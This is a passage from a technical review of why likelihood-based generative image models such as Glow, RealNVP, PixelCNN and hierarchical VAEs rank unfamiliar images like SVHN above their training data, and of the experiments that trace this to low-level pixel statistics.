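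So larger structure moves the ranking in the right direction, but its contribution would have to be more than eight times as large to make the two averages equal. The full PixelCNN's AUROC on this pair was 11.3%. Four hundred bits is still a huge difference in likelihood, and Zhang and colleagues built a detector that isolates it by subtracting the local model's score from the full model's.

The local model is also a good density model by ordinary standards. It reaches 3.25 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, better than the 3.40 that Schirrmeister and colleagues got from a Glow with access to the whole image. A model can evidently reach a good likelihood on CIFAR-10 without learning much about animals or vehicles.

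Another result from Zhang and colleagues complicates the premise that natural images share their low-level features. They trained the local model on ImageNet photographs at 32 × 32 pixels, and it needed 3.51 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10. Training on CIFAR-10 instead saves 0.26 bits per dimension, or about 800 bits per image, which is twice the saving from modelling larger structure. Local statistics can therefore provide considerable information about which dataset an image comes from.

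Some of the extra 800 bits may come from differences in how each dataset's creators shrank and stored the images. That would explain why a Glow trained on Tiny Images lost only about 0.01 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, which is a subset of Tiny Images. The extra bits don't prevent the reversed ranking, because the difference in smoothness between CIFAR-10 and SVHN accounts for several times as many.

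### Whether "non-local" means "semantic"

Zhang and colleagues varied the window size to see what larger structure contributes. The table gives bits per dimension for local models trained on FashionMNIST.

| Window | FashionMNIST | MNIST | KMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 3.17 | 1.54 | 2.54 |
| 5 × 5 | 2.93 | 1.48 | 2.43 |
| 7 × 7 | 2.89 | 1.49 | 2.44 |
| 9 × 9 | 2.88 | 1.50 | 2.46 |
| 11 × 11 | 2.88 | 1.51 | 2.47 |

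Enlarging the window from 3 × 3 to 5 × 5 helps on all three datasets. Enlarging it further helps slightly on clothing and hurts slightly on characters. Zhang and colleagues conclude that datasets don't share non-local features, and that a model which learns them overfits to its training dataset.

The direction is consistent, but the effect is tiny. Between the 5 × 5 and 11 × 11 windows, the score for MNIST worsens by 0.03 bits per dimension, or about 24 bits per image. In a similar test on CIFAR-10, larger windows improved the scores for both CIFAR-10, from 3.38 to 3.25, and SVHN, from 2.21 to 2.15. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their colour model had too little capacity to overfit.

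The 400 bits are not necessarily the part of the likelihood that depends on content. Images sampled from the local model give some evidence that they are, since these images are consistent from one pixel to the next but show nothing recognisable. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that "non-local" has no rigorous definition, and a feature can be non-local without being semantic, or semantic without being non-local.

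Some large-scale regularities have little to do with content, such as a gradual change in lighting across the frame, a limited range of colours, or a texture that repeats at intervals of more than three pixels. A full model can save bits on all of these without representing any object. A small window can also contain content. In a 32-pixel image, seven pixels are more than a fifth of the width, enough for an eye or part of a wheel, though they would cover only 3% of the width of a 224-pixel photograph. Content could therefore contribute more or less than the 400 bits. That figure also depends on how well this particular PixelCNN learned larger structure, and a better model might save more.

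### Fully connected layers

The local model keeps only low-level features. Schirrmeister and colleagues removed the architecture's built-in preference for neighbouring pixels, which is closer to the opposite change.

Glow's convolutional layers combine only neighbouring values. Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced them with fully connected layers, which treat the image as one long list of numbers and connect every input to every output. Such a network can learn which pixels are neighbours only from the data.

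| Glow trained on FashionMNIST | Convolutional | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per dimension on FashionMNIST | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| AUROC against MNIST | 15% | 81% |

The fully connected model was much worse than the convolutional one at predicting clothing images, by 1.9 bits per dimension or nearly 1,500 bits per image, but much better at distinguishing them from digits. The likelihoods from models trained on FashionMNIST and MNIST had a Spearman correlation of 0.85 when the models were convolutional and −0.2 when they were fully connected.

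This is strong evidence that maximising likelihood doesn't inevitably reverse the ranking, since both models had the same training objective and the same images. It is weaker evidence about the role of convolution, because the fully connected model is also shallower and fits the data poorly. To make training stable and fast, Schirrmeister and colleagues left some of its layers at their random starting values and used 8 steps at each scale, compared with 32 in the convolutional model.

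The fully connected model may have reached an AUROC of 81% without recognising clothing, because such a network can easily learn how bright each position in the frame tends to be. FashionMNIST items usually fill the middle of the image, and digits leave much of it black, so a rough template of the average item might be enough to separate them. That template would be a global feature but hardly a semantic one. CIFAR-10 photographs have no such fixed layout, and Schirrmeister and colleagues report no AUROC for the fully connected model on colour images.

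### Masks and bottlenecks

Kirichenko and colleagues kept RealNVP mostly intact but changed which pixels it could use to predict the others. RealNVP consists of *coupling layers*. Each layer uses a mask to split the image into two parts, then leaves one part unchanged and uses it to transform the other. The likelihood is high when the unchanged part predicts the other accurately.

The standard checkerboard mask hides every other pixel, so each hidden pixel has visible neighbours on all sides. Kirichenko and colleagues compared it with two alternatives in flows of the same size:

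- A *horizontal mask* hides the top or bottom half of the image, so most hidden pixels have no visible neighbours. But one layer can still store information about the top half in the bottom half, and the next layer can use it to reconstruct the top.
- A *cycle mask* divides the image into quarters and uses each quarter to transform the next. Information about a quarter has to pass through several layers before it can help to predict that quarter again, which makes the same shortcut harder.

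With the checkerboard mask, a flow trained on FashionMNIST gave higher likelihoods to MNIST than to its training dataset, and one trained on CelebA did the same with SVHN, as usual. The horizontal mask narrowed both gaps but didn't close them. With the cycle mask, FashionMNIST scored higher than MNIST on average, but CelebA still scored slightly lower than SVHN.

Kirichenko and colleagues also made a second change, restricting the small networks inside the coupling layers with a *bottleneck*, a pair of layers that reduces the information to a few numbers and then expands it again. A network with a narrow bottleneck can't copy the fine detail of its input to its output, so it can pass on only a summary.

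On FashionMNIST, bottlenecks of 100, 50 and 10 numbers all reversed the usual ranking, so that clothing scored higher than digits. Their scores overlapped most with the bottleneck of 100. As the bottleneck narrowed, the likelihood of the digits fell while that of the clothing stayed the same, so in this case better detection didn't require a worse fit. With the narrowest bottleneck, some of the network's intermediate predictions for a handwritten digit looked like items of clothing.

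On CelebA, with bottlenecks of 150, 80 and 30, the ranking again improved, but SVHN still ranked slightly higher. Kirichenko and colleagues acknowledge that neither change completely solves the problem. They present the results as histograms, so it is hard to tell how useful the modified flows would be as detectors.

A plausible explanation for the difference between the two datasets is that many SVHN images consist of a nearly uniform background and a digit or two in another colour. A few numbers can describe most of such an image, so the flow can predict it fairly well even with a narrow bottleneck. The bottleneck therefore doesn't remove the advantage these images get from having little fine detail.

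### Training a flow to reject other images

Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVP to raise the likelihood of one dataset and lower that of another. The penalty on the second dataset applied only to images whose likelihood was above a fixed floor, since the likelihood could otherwise fall without limit. The experiment showed that flows are powerful enough to represent the difference between datasets, so a lack of power doesn't explain why they fail as detectors.

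The flow clearly separated the two datasets in every pairing tested, in both directions: CIFAR-10 with SVHN, CIFAR-10 with CelebA, and FashionMNIST with MNIST. But it didn't learn to reject unfamiliar images in general. A flow trained to accept CIFAR-10 and reject CelebA still gave SVHN about the same likelihoods as CIFAR-10, and one trained to reject SVHN instead did the same for CelebA.

This shows that the flow has enough capacity to separate these pairs. But it may not have learned anything about content, because it could separate CIFAR-10 from SVHN just by giving smooth images low likelihoods. The failure on a third dataset is consistent with some shortcut of this kind.

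In a more demanding test, Schirrmeister and colleagues trained Glow on CIFAR-10 with an added penalty that pushed its likelihoods for images from Tiny Images below those from a second Glow trained on Tiny Images. The table gives the AUROC of the plain likelihood with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution set. LSUN is a collection of scene photographs.

| OOD images | Ordinary training | Training with the penalty |
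|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8.8% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 51.7% | 84.9% |
| LSUN | 69.3% | 94.9% |

The varied collection worked much better than a single dataset. With it, Schirrmeister and colleagues got a high AUROC on SVHN's house numbers without using SVHN in training. The CIFAR-100 result is more informative about content, because CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have nearly the same low-level statistics. A flow that separates them with an AUROC of 84.9% must be using something else, probably the kinds of object they show.

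CIFAR-100's images came from Tiny Images, so they aren't entirely unfamiliar to this model. Schirrmeister and colleagues used a random million of the 80 million Tiny Images, which probably left out most CIFAR-100 images but would have included many similar ones. The experiment therefore shows that Glow can represent such differences when the training objective rewards it. Maximising the likelihood of CIFAR-10 alone evidently doesn't reward it enough.

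### Training on the most complex images

A model might assign higher likelihood to simple images because its training data contained many of them. To test this, Lu and colleagues sorted the CIFAR-10 training images by likelihood under a fully trained model and trained a new model on only the least likely tenth, which are busy and textured. In an extreme version, they trained on only the least likely image, which was the same under iGPT, Glow and PixelCNN++.

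They then compared how the new and original models ranked the CIFAR-10 test images. The table gives Spearman correlations with the original model's ranking. Where it gives two values, they come from different points in training.

| Model | Trained on the least likely 10% | Trained on one image | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| iGPT | 0.80 and 0.94 | 0.96 and 0.94 | 0.03 |
| Glow | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.89 and 0.84 | 0.48 |
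| PixelCNN++ | 0.91 and 0.98 | 0.13 and 0.13 | 0.02 |

All three models still produced nearly the same ranking when trained on only the most complex tenth of the images. They gave the highest likelihoods to plain images of a kind almost absent from their training data. An abundance of simple images in the training set therefore can't be the main reason that such images get higher likelihoods.

Before training, iGPT and PixelCNN++ ranked images in an order unrelated to their ranking after training, so their preference for simple images develops during training. Glow's ranking before training already agreed moderately with its ranking afterwards. Lu and colleagues infer that Glow's architecture is biased towards simple images and that training strengthens this bias.

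The low-level argument could explain the single-image results. A 32 × 32 colour photograph contains 3,072 values to predict, and even a busy one has many places where neighbouring pixels are similar. A model could learn from these that a pixel usually resembles its neighbours, and this rule alone would lead it to assign smooth images higher likelihoods. If so, one image is enough because the rule is so simple.

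PixelCNN++ is the exception, because after training on a single image it ranked test images largely by how closely they resembled that image. Lu and colleagues suspect that it overfitted to the image's colours and textures. Colours and textures are also low-level features, so this result is stronger evidence against a universal preference for simplicity than against the low-level argument.

### Adding class labels

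None of the models above received any information about what its training images show. Class labels provide some of this information and might lead a model to represent content.

*On Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* tests this with networks that turn an image into a single number, its energy. The density is proportional to e^(−energy). Unlike a flow, such a network doesn't have to be invertible, so it can discard irrelevant detail. A classifier's outputs for the different classes can also be combined into an energy, so one network can learn the density and the labels together.

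The paper trains these networks in three ways. *Contrastive divergence* lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of images sampled from the model. *Score matching* fits the slope of the log-density and doesn't need samples from the model. *VERA* trains a second network to supply the samples.

The results are in average precision, not AUROC. With equal numbers of in-distribution and OOD images, random guessing gives about 50% and a completely reversed ranking about 31%. The last column gives results for energy-based models whose input was features from a separately trained classifier.

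| In-distribution and OOD sets | Training method | Pixels | Pixels and labels | Classifier features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, MNIST | Contrastive divergence | 32% | 83% | 93% |
| | Score matching | 68% | 99% | 96% |
| | VERA | 68% | 100% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | Contrastive divergence | 61% | 45% | 97% |
| | Score matching | 46% | 47% | 75% |
| | VERA | 37% | 38% | 84% |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | Contrastive divergence | 51% | 50% | 78% |
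| | Score matching | 54% | 63% | 85% |
| | VERA | 56% | 61% | 77% |

Energy-based models trained without labels do not consistently outperform a Glow, which scored 32% on SVHN and 58% on CIFAR-100. Being able to discard image detail is evidently not enough to make a network discard the right parts of it.

Labels greatly improved detection on FashionMNIST. On CIFAR-10 they helped slightly against CIFAR-100 with two of the three methods, but did not help against SVHN. The SVHN result got worse with contrastive divergence, but this may be chance, because the result without labels had a standard deviation of 25 points between runs.

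All these figures may somewhat overstate detection performance, because the paper's final models were selected by how well they detected validation images from some of the same OOD datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-100.

The paper also tests the effect of smoothness by scoring random noise averaged over blocks of different sizes, a variation on an experiment that Serrà and colleagues ran with Glow. An energy-based model without labels gave higher densities to smoother noise, but smoothness made no difference to the densities from a model with labels. The paper also modifies clothing images to increase their density under each model. The images became almost unrecognisable under the model without labels, while most still looked like the same type of clothing under the model with labels.

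However, labels usually made the models worse at rejecting random noise and flat colours, which are easy to reject by other means. Elflein's master's thesis, *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (2021), which gives a fuller account of these experiments, attributes this to the part of the training objective that rewards correct classification. That part depends only on how the classes compare with one another, so it doesn't limit the total density. When it had a large weight, the density grew exponentially with distance from the training data. Such a function can't be a valid density, because its total over all inputs would be infinite. Elflein found that forcing the last layer's weights to be negative made the density decrease far from the data, which improved detection of noise and flat colours.

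Bottlenecks (narrow layers inside the network) gave mixed results here too. They improved the average result on natural images, but with contrastive divergence they did not help on every dataset. Average precision rose from 61% to 78% on SVHN and fell from 54% to 44% on LSUN.

### Replacing pixels with learned features

The classifier features in the last column of the table improved every CIFAR-10 result, including those that labels alone did not change. A classifier's internal features mostly describe what is in an image, so a density over them depends far less on low-level detail.

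Kirichenko and colleagues had found the same with flows. They passed images through EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and used its 1,792 features as the input to RealNVP. The table compares AUROCs.

| Trained on | OOD images | Pixels | EfficientNet features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | SVHN | 6.3% | 99.99% |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 67.7% | 99.99% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 6.0% | 73.3% |
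| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 56.0% | 99.99% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 99.98% |
| SVHN | CelebA | 99.0% | 100% |

If the training data had no effect on the ranking, the two AUROCs for CIFAR-10 and SVHN would add up to 100%. They add up to 104% with pixels and 173% with features, so with features the flow's likelihoods depend strongly on which dataset it was trained on. The smaller number of inputs is unlikely to explain this, since the 1,792 features are more than half as many as the 3,072 pixel values.

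CIFAR-10 against SVHN remains the weakest result. One possible reason is that EfficientNet was trained to distinguish ImageNet's categories, which are mostly animals and objects. That training did little to encourage features for digits, so house numbers may end up in an unremarkable region of its feature space. CIFAR-10's ten varied classes also spread over more of that space than faces do, so unfamiliar images are more likely to look typical.

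Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested whether likelihood fails only when computed on pixels. They trained a diffusion model on features from a ResNet-18 classifier, which had learned from the labels of the in-distribution set. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution set, likelihood reached an AUROC of 93.3% on SVHN and 86.5% on CIFAR-100. A second score, the density of the noise vector to which the model maps the features, reached 93.9% and 88.5%.

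They also compared the diffusion model with simpler methods on the same features. One fits a single Gaussian. Another, *k nearest neighbours*, measures the distance to the closest training images without estimating a density. The table gives average AUROCs for near-OOD and far-OOD datasets, where near-OOD images are closer to the training data. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

| In-distribution set | OOD group | Diffusion likelihood | Gaussian | Nearest neighbours |
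|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 87.3% | 69.2% | 90.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 91.7% | 75.4% | 93.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 76.2% | 70.5% | 80.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 79.4% | 67.2% | 82.4% |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 52.2% | 70.9% | 81.6% |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 63.8% | 77.2% | 93.2% |

On CIFAR-10, the diffusion likelihood does far better than pixel likelihoods usually do. On ImageNet-200, it is close to chance for near-OOD images and does worse than even a single Gaussian. Järve and colleagues suspect that their diffusion model was too small or needed longer training for 200 classes. The features can't be the problem, because nearest neighbours worked well with them.

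Nearest neighbours also beat the diffusion likelihood in every row. This suggests that most of the improvement over pixels comes from the features, and that an elaborate density model adds little beyond a simple distance.

The features contain information that a generative model trained on the same images wouldn't have, because ResNet-18 learned from CIFAR-10's labels and EfficientNet from ImageNet's much larger labelled collection. These experiments show that a model's likelihood can reflect an image's content when the model's input already describes that content. They leave open whether a generative model could learn such a description by maximising the likelihood of pixels, which is what the original detectors relied on.

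Learned features don't always remove the preference for simple images. Lu and colleagues derived a density from I-JEPA, which learns its features without labels, and it still favoured images that compress well. Their calculation includes how strongly the network stretches the space around each image, which makes the result resemble a density over pixels, whereas Järve and colleagues measured the density of the features alone. The two approaches can rank images quite differently even with the same network, so "likelihood on learned features" doesn't refer to a single score.

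### Different features, different blind spots

A network that ignores low-level detail should also miss changes in it. In *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models*, Bhuyan (2026) trained separate diffusion models on CIFAR-10 features from three networks. CLIP learned to match images with text, DINOv2 learned from images without labels, and ResNet-50 is a larger relative of ResNet-18. The table gives AUROCs for the likelihood of each network's features after rescaling them to a common range. The corrupted images are CIFAR-10 photographs with damage such as noise or blur.

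| Features | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 97.7% | 84.1% | 90.7% |
| DINOv2 | 85.9% | 96.3% | 56.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 77.0% | 98.1% |

DINOv2 features gave the best result on CIFAR-100, which differs in the kinds of object but not in style. They were barely better than chance on corrupted images, which show the same kinds of object in a different style. ResNet-50 features had the opposite strengths. DINOv2 features may be acceptable if only content matters, but a user who also wants warnings about a faulty camera would need different features.

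Bhuyan found that a test could predict these strengths without any OOD dataset. Blurring and adding noise to CIFAR-10 images lowered the average log-likelihood by 4,171 with ResNet-50 features but only 81 with DINOv2 features. Six models, two for each network, ranked in the same order by the size of this drop as by AUROC on corrupted images. This perfect agreement is less surprising because the sample is small and the test uses damage similar to that in the corrupted dataset.

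The final detector combines all three networks. For each one, it computes the share of held-out CIFAR-10 images that have a lower likelihood than the test image. If 2% of them do, the value is 0.02. The detector then takes the smallest of the three values, so a very low value from any one network is enough to flag the image.

Taking the smallest of several values also causes more false alarms. If the three networks were independent and each flagged 5% of familiar images, together they would flag 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Bhuyan therefore sets the final threshold on held-out CIFAR-10 images after combining the values. The combined detector reached an AUROC of at least 94% on SVHN, CIFAR-100, corrupted CIFAR-10 images and a set of texture photographs.

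## Where low-level and high-level information sits inside the models

Retraining a model under different conditions shows what its likelihood depends on, but not how that dependence arises. Researchers have therefore also examined which parts of trained models respond to fine detail and which to larger shapes. Flows and hierarchical VAEs suit this work because they compute an image's score as a sum of terms, each from a particular part of the network.

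### What a coupling layer is trained to do

RealNVP and Glow consist mainly of *affine coupling layers*, which keep the visible pixels v and use them to transform the pixels h that a mask hides:

h′ = (h + t(v)) · exp(s(v))

A small network computes the shift t and the log-scale s for every hidden pixel, using only the visible ones. This makes the layer easy to reverse, because the visible pixels are still there to compute s and t again. It also simplifies the log-determinant, the stretching term of a flow's likelihood. For one layer it is just the sum of the scale outputs:

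log |det| = Σᵢ sᵢ(v)

The log-likelihood is the total of these sums over all the layers plus the log-density of the final noise vector (the latent code) under a Gaussian centred on zero.

Kirichenko and colleagues point out a trade-off between these two parts. Raising s by 1 for some pixel adds 1 to the log-determinant, but it also multiplies the pixel's output by about 2.7, which moves the latent code away from zero and lowers its Gaussian density. A large s therefore raises the likelihood only if h + t is already close to zero, which means that −t must predict the hidden pixel well.

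The trade-off is easy to calculate for a single pixel whose output goes straight into the latent code. If the prediction error h + t has a typical size σ, the pixel contributes on average

s − ½σ²e²ˢ + constant

The log-likelihood is highest when s = −log σ, where it equals −log σ − ½ + constant. Halving the error therefore adds log 2, or one bit. Glow's gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN is slightly more than one bit per dimension, roughly what this calculation would give if the error on hidden pixels were about half as large for SVHN as for CIFAR-10.

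This trade-off only requires that whatever the layers learned to use for prediction also works on the new image, even if that image does not resemble the training set.

### Predictions for unfamiliar images

To find out what the layers use, Kirichenko and colleagues displayed the scale and shift outputs as pictures. In one of their flows, a small RealNVP with two coupling layers and checkerboard masks, trained on FashionMNIST, the shift outputs matched the hidden pixels well for both clothing and handwritten digits. The scale outputs were largest in the background and in big patches of a single colour, where the network only has to predict that a pixel surrounded by black is also black. This explains how plain backgrounds raise the likelihood in a flow.

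A larger RealNVP trained on ImageNet behaved the same way in its first layers when given a celebrity's face. RealNVP and Glow also use a second kind of mask. The flow first rearranges the image so that the four pixels of each 2 × 2 block go into separate channels, then hides half of the channels. This mask is just as local as the first kind, because the hidden pixels still have visible neighbours from the same block.

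Prediction from neighbours is not the only mechanism. Kirichenko and colleagues found another with horizontal masks, which hide the top or bottom half of the image. They followed clothing and digits through a three-layer flow trained on clothing:

1. The first layer transforms the bottom half using the top half. It predicts the bottom half poorly and doesn't seem to change the image much.
2. The second layer transforms the top half using the bottom half, and its prediction is almost perfect.
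3. The third layer transforms the bottom half again, this time with an almost perfect prediction.

The good predictions for clothing could come from training on clothing, but a network never trained on digits can't infer the top half of a digit from the bottom half. The first layer must have added information about the top half to the bottom half, in a form too faint to notice in the pictures, and the second layer must have decoded it. Kirichenko and colleagues call this *coupling layer co-adaptation*. The layers can develop this shared code because they are trained together, and the code evidently works for shapes that are absent from the training data.

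This demonstration is convincing because the horizontal masks rule out most neighbouring pixels as a source of the prediction. With a checkerboard mask, an accurate prediction could come from the neighbours, co-adaptation or both. Kirichenko and colleagues only hypothesise that co-adaptation also occurs with the standard masks, so its contribution to the likelihoods of ordinary flows is unknown.

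The pictures also show only a few layers in detail. An anonymous conference reviewer of Kirichenko and colleagues' paper objected that the later layers of the larger flows seemed to perform more complex operations over longer distances. The reviewer pointed out that the first layers of an image classifier detect little more than edges, yet the whole network can tell cats from dogs. The explanation holds only if the first layers supply most of the log-determinant, and the paper didn't measure each layer's contribution.

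### Which term sets the ranking

Lu and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by their likelihood under Glow and by each of the likelihood's two terms. The ranking by likelihood had a Spearman correlation of 0.9975 with the ranking by the whole log-determinant and 0.588 with the ranking by the density of the latent code.

In Glow, the sum of the scale outputs is the only part of the log-determinant that differs between images, because the other operations, such as the mixing of channels, stretch every image by the same amount. A correlation of 0.9975 therefore means that Glow ranks images almost entirely by the size of its scale outputs, that is, by how well the coupling layers predict their pixels.

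Lu and colleagues suggest that the latent density matters so little because the log-density of a standard Gaussian depends only on a vector's length, and in high dimensions nearly all random vectors have about the same length. For a latent code of 3,072 independent Gaussian values, the log-density would have a standard deviation of only about 57 bits. The log-determinant is not restricted in this way, and likelihoods can differ by thousands of bits between a plain image and a busy one. Lu and colleagues do not claim that this argument applies in every case or is sufficient by itself.

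The log-determinant does not fully explain the reversed ranking, which weakens the case for leaving it out of a detector. In their original study, Nalisnick and colleagues split the likelihood of a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 into its two terms. The latent density was slightly lower for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, as a detector would need, but the log-determinant was clearly higher and outweighed it. They then trained a version of Glow whose coupling layers could shift pixels but not scale them. SVHN still had higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 under this *constant-volume* flow, even though its log-determinant is the same for every image and so can't affect the ranking.

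The calculation for a single pixel suggests why. With s fixed, the pixel contributes −½σ²e²ˢ plus a constant, which still rises as the prediction error σ shrinks. Predictable pixels now have latent values close to the centre of the Gaussian, so smooth images get their advantage from the latent density instead of the log-determinant.

This fits Osada and colleagues' finding that simpler images have higher latent densities even in flows whose log-determinant cannot vary. When the log-determinant can vary, they describe the latent density as comparatively insensitive to complexity, and they attribute the joint rise of the two terms to training balancing them. So Glow's preference for smooth images appears in the log-determinant, but removing that term doesn't remove the preference.

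### Edges in the latent code

An ideal flow would turn every training image into noise with no visible structure. In RealNVP and Glow, each value of the latent code corresponds to a position in the image, so Kirichenko and colleagues could display the codes as images and look for remaining structure.

The codes looked noisy for both clothing and digits, but the edges of the digits were recognisable. Some of that noise comes from the scoring procedure, which adds a small random amount to each pixel because flows need continuous values. Averaging the codes over 40 rounds of added noise made the edges of the original image much clearer. In the codes of a RealNVP trained on CelebA, the outlines of house numbers and some edges of the faces were visible.

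RealNVP rescales its internal values using averages collected during training. When Kirichenko and colleagues used averages from the current batch of images instead, the contrast between familiar and unfamiliar images became sharper. The shape of a digit was clearly visible in its code, while the code for an item of clothing showed no structure.

Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that flows represent images by their visual appearance rather than their semantic content. Their pictures of the latent code support the first part of this claim better than the second. A reviewer of the paper argued that information about the object could be spread across the whole code, where nobody would recognise it by eye. Visible edges may also be weak evidence of what the network learned in training, since even an ordinary image classifier with a few small convolutions keeps a rough map of its input. The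 reviewer suggested measuring how strongly each latent value depends on each pixel, which would show how local the code is.

Another experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues suggests that their flow had learned something about content. They took a RealNVP trained on CelebA and computed the latent codes of images from CelebA, SVHN and CIFAR-10. In each code, they replaced the values for the central 10 × 10 square of the image with Gaussian noise, then ran the flow backwards. The area outside the square stayed almost the same, which confirms that latent values correspond to positions in the image. Inside the square, the flow generated a face that partly matched the background, even when the original image showed a house number.

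The flow can generate faces, which a model that captured only correlations between neighbouring pixels could not do. It must therefore encode some information about what its training images show, even though its likelihoods hardly reflect this information. A reviewer of Kirichenko and colleagues' paper made the same point, estimating that an image's content takes up perhaps 20 bits, compared with 20,000 for its pixels, so tiny variations in pixel statistics can hide the content.

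### Glow's three scales

If a flow contains both kinds of information, they may be in different places. Schirrmeister and colleagues looked for them in Glow, which processes an image at three successive scales, on grids of 16 × 16, 8 × 8 and 4 × 4 positions. After each of the first two scales, half of the values become part of the latent code and the other half continue to the next scale.

| Scale | Grid | Part of the latent code | Number of values |
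|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16 × 16 | z₁ | 1,536 |
| Second | 8 × 8 | z₂ | 768 |
| Third | 4 × 4 | z₃ | 768 |

The log-likelihood is then a sum of three contributions:

log p(x) = c₁(x) + c₂(x) + c₃(x)

cᵢ(x) = log p(zᵢ) + log |det ∂yᵢ/∂hᵢ₋₁|

Here hᵢ₋₁ is the input to scale i, h₀ is the image, and yᵢ is the scale's full output. Each contribution has its own latent density and log-determinant, the same form as the likelihood of a whole flow. Many versions of Glow let the expected values of z₁ depend on z₂, and those of z₂ on z₃. Schirrmeister and colleagues left out this dependence without appreciably worsening bits per dimension.

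The first experiment used a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 to swap parts of the latent code between images. It combined z₁ and z₂ from an SVHN image with z₃ from a CIFAR-10 image and ran the flow backwards to produce a picture, then did the same with the roles reversed. In the examples shown, z₃ alone determined what kind of object appeared.

In a second experiment, they kept an image's z₃ fixed and adjusted z₁ and z₂ step by step to raise the likelihood as far as possible. The fine structure blurred away until only the overall shape was left. This shows that the likelihood rises as the details become smoother.

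The swaps show that z₃ contains enough information to identify the object, but they don't show that Glow separates the kind of object from the coarse arrangement of light and colour. With 768 values, z₃ has as many values as a 16 × 16 colour thumbnail, and people can often recognise a horse or a digit at that size. Adding the fine detail of a house number to a thumbnail of a horse would still give a picture of a horse.

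Comparing Glow models trained on different datasets provides stronger evidence, because it doesn't rely on selected pictures. The models' full likelihoods had an average correlation of 0.99, while the contributions of the last scale had an average correlation of only 0.26. The combined contribution of the first two scales correlated very strongly between a model trained on CIFAR-10 and one trained on SVHN. It also varied over a much larger range than the last scale's contribution, so it determines the ranking when all three scales' contributions are added.

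The first two scales thus behave like a general model of natural images, and most of the information specific to the training set is in the last one. The differences at the last scale help detect OOD images, so the low correlation there is not just the result of erratic contributions. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution set and SVHN as the OOD set, the AUROC was 7.0% for the first scale, 13.5% for the second and 92.9% for the last. This also answers part of the reviewer's objection about early layers, at least for Glow, because the ranking is reversed in the first two of the three scales.

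Even so, a part of the code that identifies the object doesn't necessarily detect unfamiliar objects well. Against CIFAR-100, whose images differ from CIFAR-10 mainly in their classes, the last scale's AUROC was only 60.0%. The score depends on how probable z₃ is, and training doesn't require an unfamiliar object to have an improbable z₃. A camel's code could be as probable as a horse's, even if the two codes differ enough to produce recognisably different animals.

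Schirrmeister and colleagues also tested brain scans, using one type of MRI for the training images and three others for the OOD images. The last scale reached 59.2% and the full likelihood 53.3%. They had expected a weak result because all the scans show the same type of object.

### The layers of a hierarchical VAE

Havtorn and colleagues found a similar division in hierarchical VAEs. In their models, the encoder computes the lowest latent variables z₁ from the image, then z₂ from z₁, and so on up to the top layer. The decoder works down from the top layer to the pixels.

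They trained one such model on FashionMNIST and another on MNIST, gave both the same images, and compared the two encoders' features at each layer. The features correlated strongly in the early layers and less in later ones. This agrees with the results for Glow's scales, but comparing features is less certain than comparing likelihoods, because two networks can represent the same information with differently arranged units, and the correlation between their features may then be low.

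Replacing latent variables shows more directly what each layer stores. Havtorn and colleagues kept the encoder's values for only the upper layers and sampled the lower ones from the model's prior, which gives a distribution over their values based on the layers above. Any detail stored only in the lower layers is then lost, and the decoder replaces it with detail typical of the training data.

This also happens with faces in BIVA, a deeper model with ten layers of latent variables. As more of the lower layers came from the prior, a pair of sunglasses turned into ordinary glasses and then disappeared. A man with long hair turned into a long-haired woman, which is a more common combination in CelebA.

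The model trained on FashionMNIST ordinarily reconstructed handwritten digits surprisingly well. But as more of the lower layers were sampled from the prior, the reconstructions looked more like clothing. The upper layers evidently cannot represent digits well. In an ordinary reconstruction, the lower layers compensate because they can represent strokes and edges of any kind, so the digit gets a high likelihood.

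These are a few chosen examples, but Havtorn and colleagues also computed average scores over whole datasets. The table gives them in bits per dimension. The greyscale scores are low because the model was trained on images with only black and white pixels.

| Trained on | Images scored | All layers from the encoder | Lowest layer from the prior | Two lowest layers from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
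| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 0.420 | 0.476 | 0.579 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.317 | 0.601 | 0.881 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.74 | 17.8 | 54.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.62 | 10.2 | 64.0 |

For the greyscale images, replacing the lowest layer is enough to correct the order of the averages. This adds 0.056 bits per dimension for clothing and 0.284 for digits, about five times as much. For the colour images, replacing only the lowest layer adds more bits for CIFAR-10 than for SVHN, probably because busy photographs contain more detail that the prior can't predict. The order changes only when the second layer is replaced too. BIVA's averages change order at the same point, with 19.7 bits for CIFAR-10 and 25.1 for SVHN.

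The ordinary score hardly reflects the upper layers, and Havtorn and colleagues attribute this to those layers having fewer values. Their greyscale model has 1,568 values in the lowest layer, 16 in the next and 8 at the top. Each layer's term in the likelihood bound is a sum over its values, so larger layers tend to contribute larger terms. In support, they calculate that the layers closest to the pixels also dominate the likelihood in a simplified model, where the decoder adds no noise and its derivatives are random Gaussian numbers.

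However, a large term affects the ranking only if it varies between images. If every value in the greyscale model varied independently and by a similar amount, the lowest layer's term would vary √(1568/8) = 14 times as much as the top layer's. If the values within a layer rose and fell together, the ratio would be 196. The real ratio depends on the trained model, and Havtorn and colleagues don't report it. Schirrmeister and colleagues did measure the corresponding ranges for Glow.

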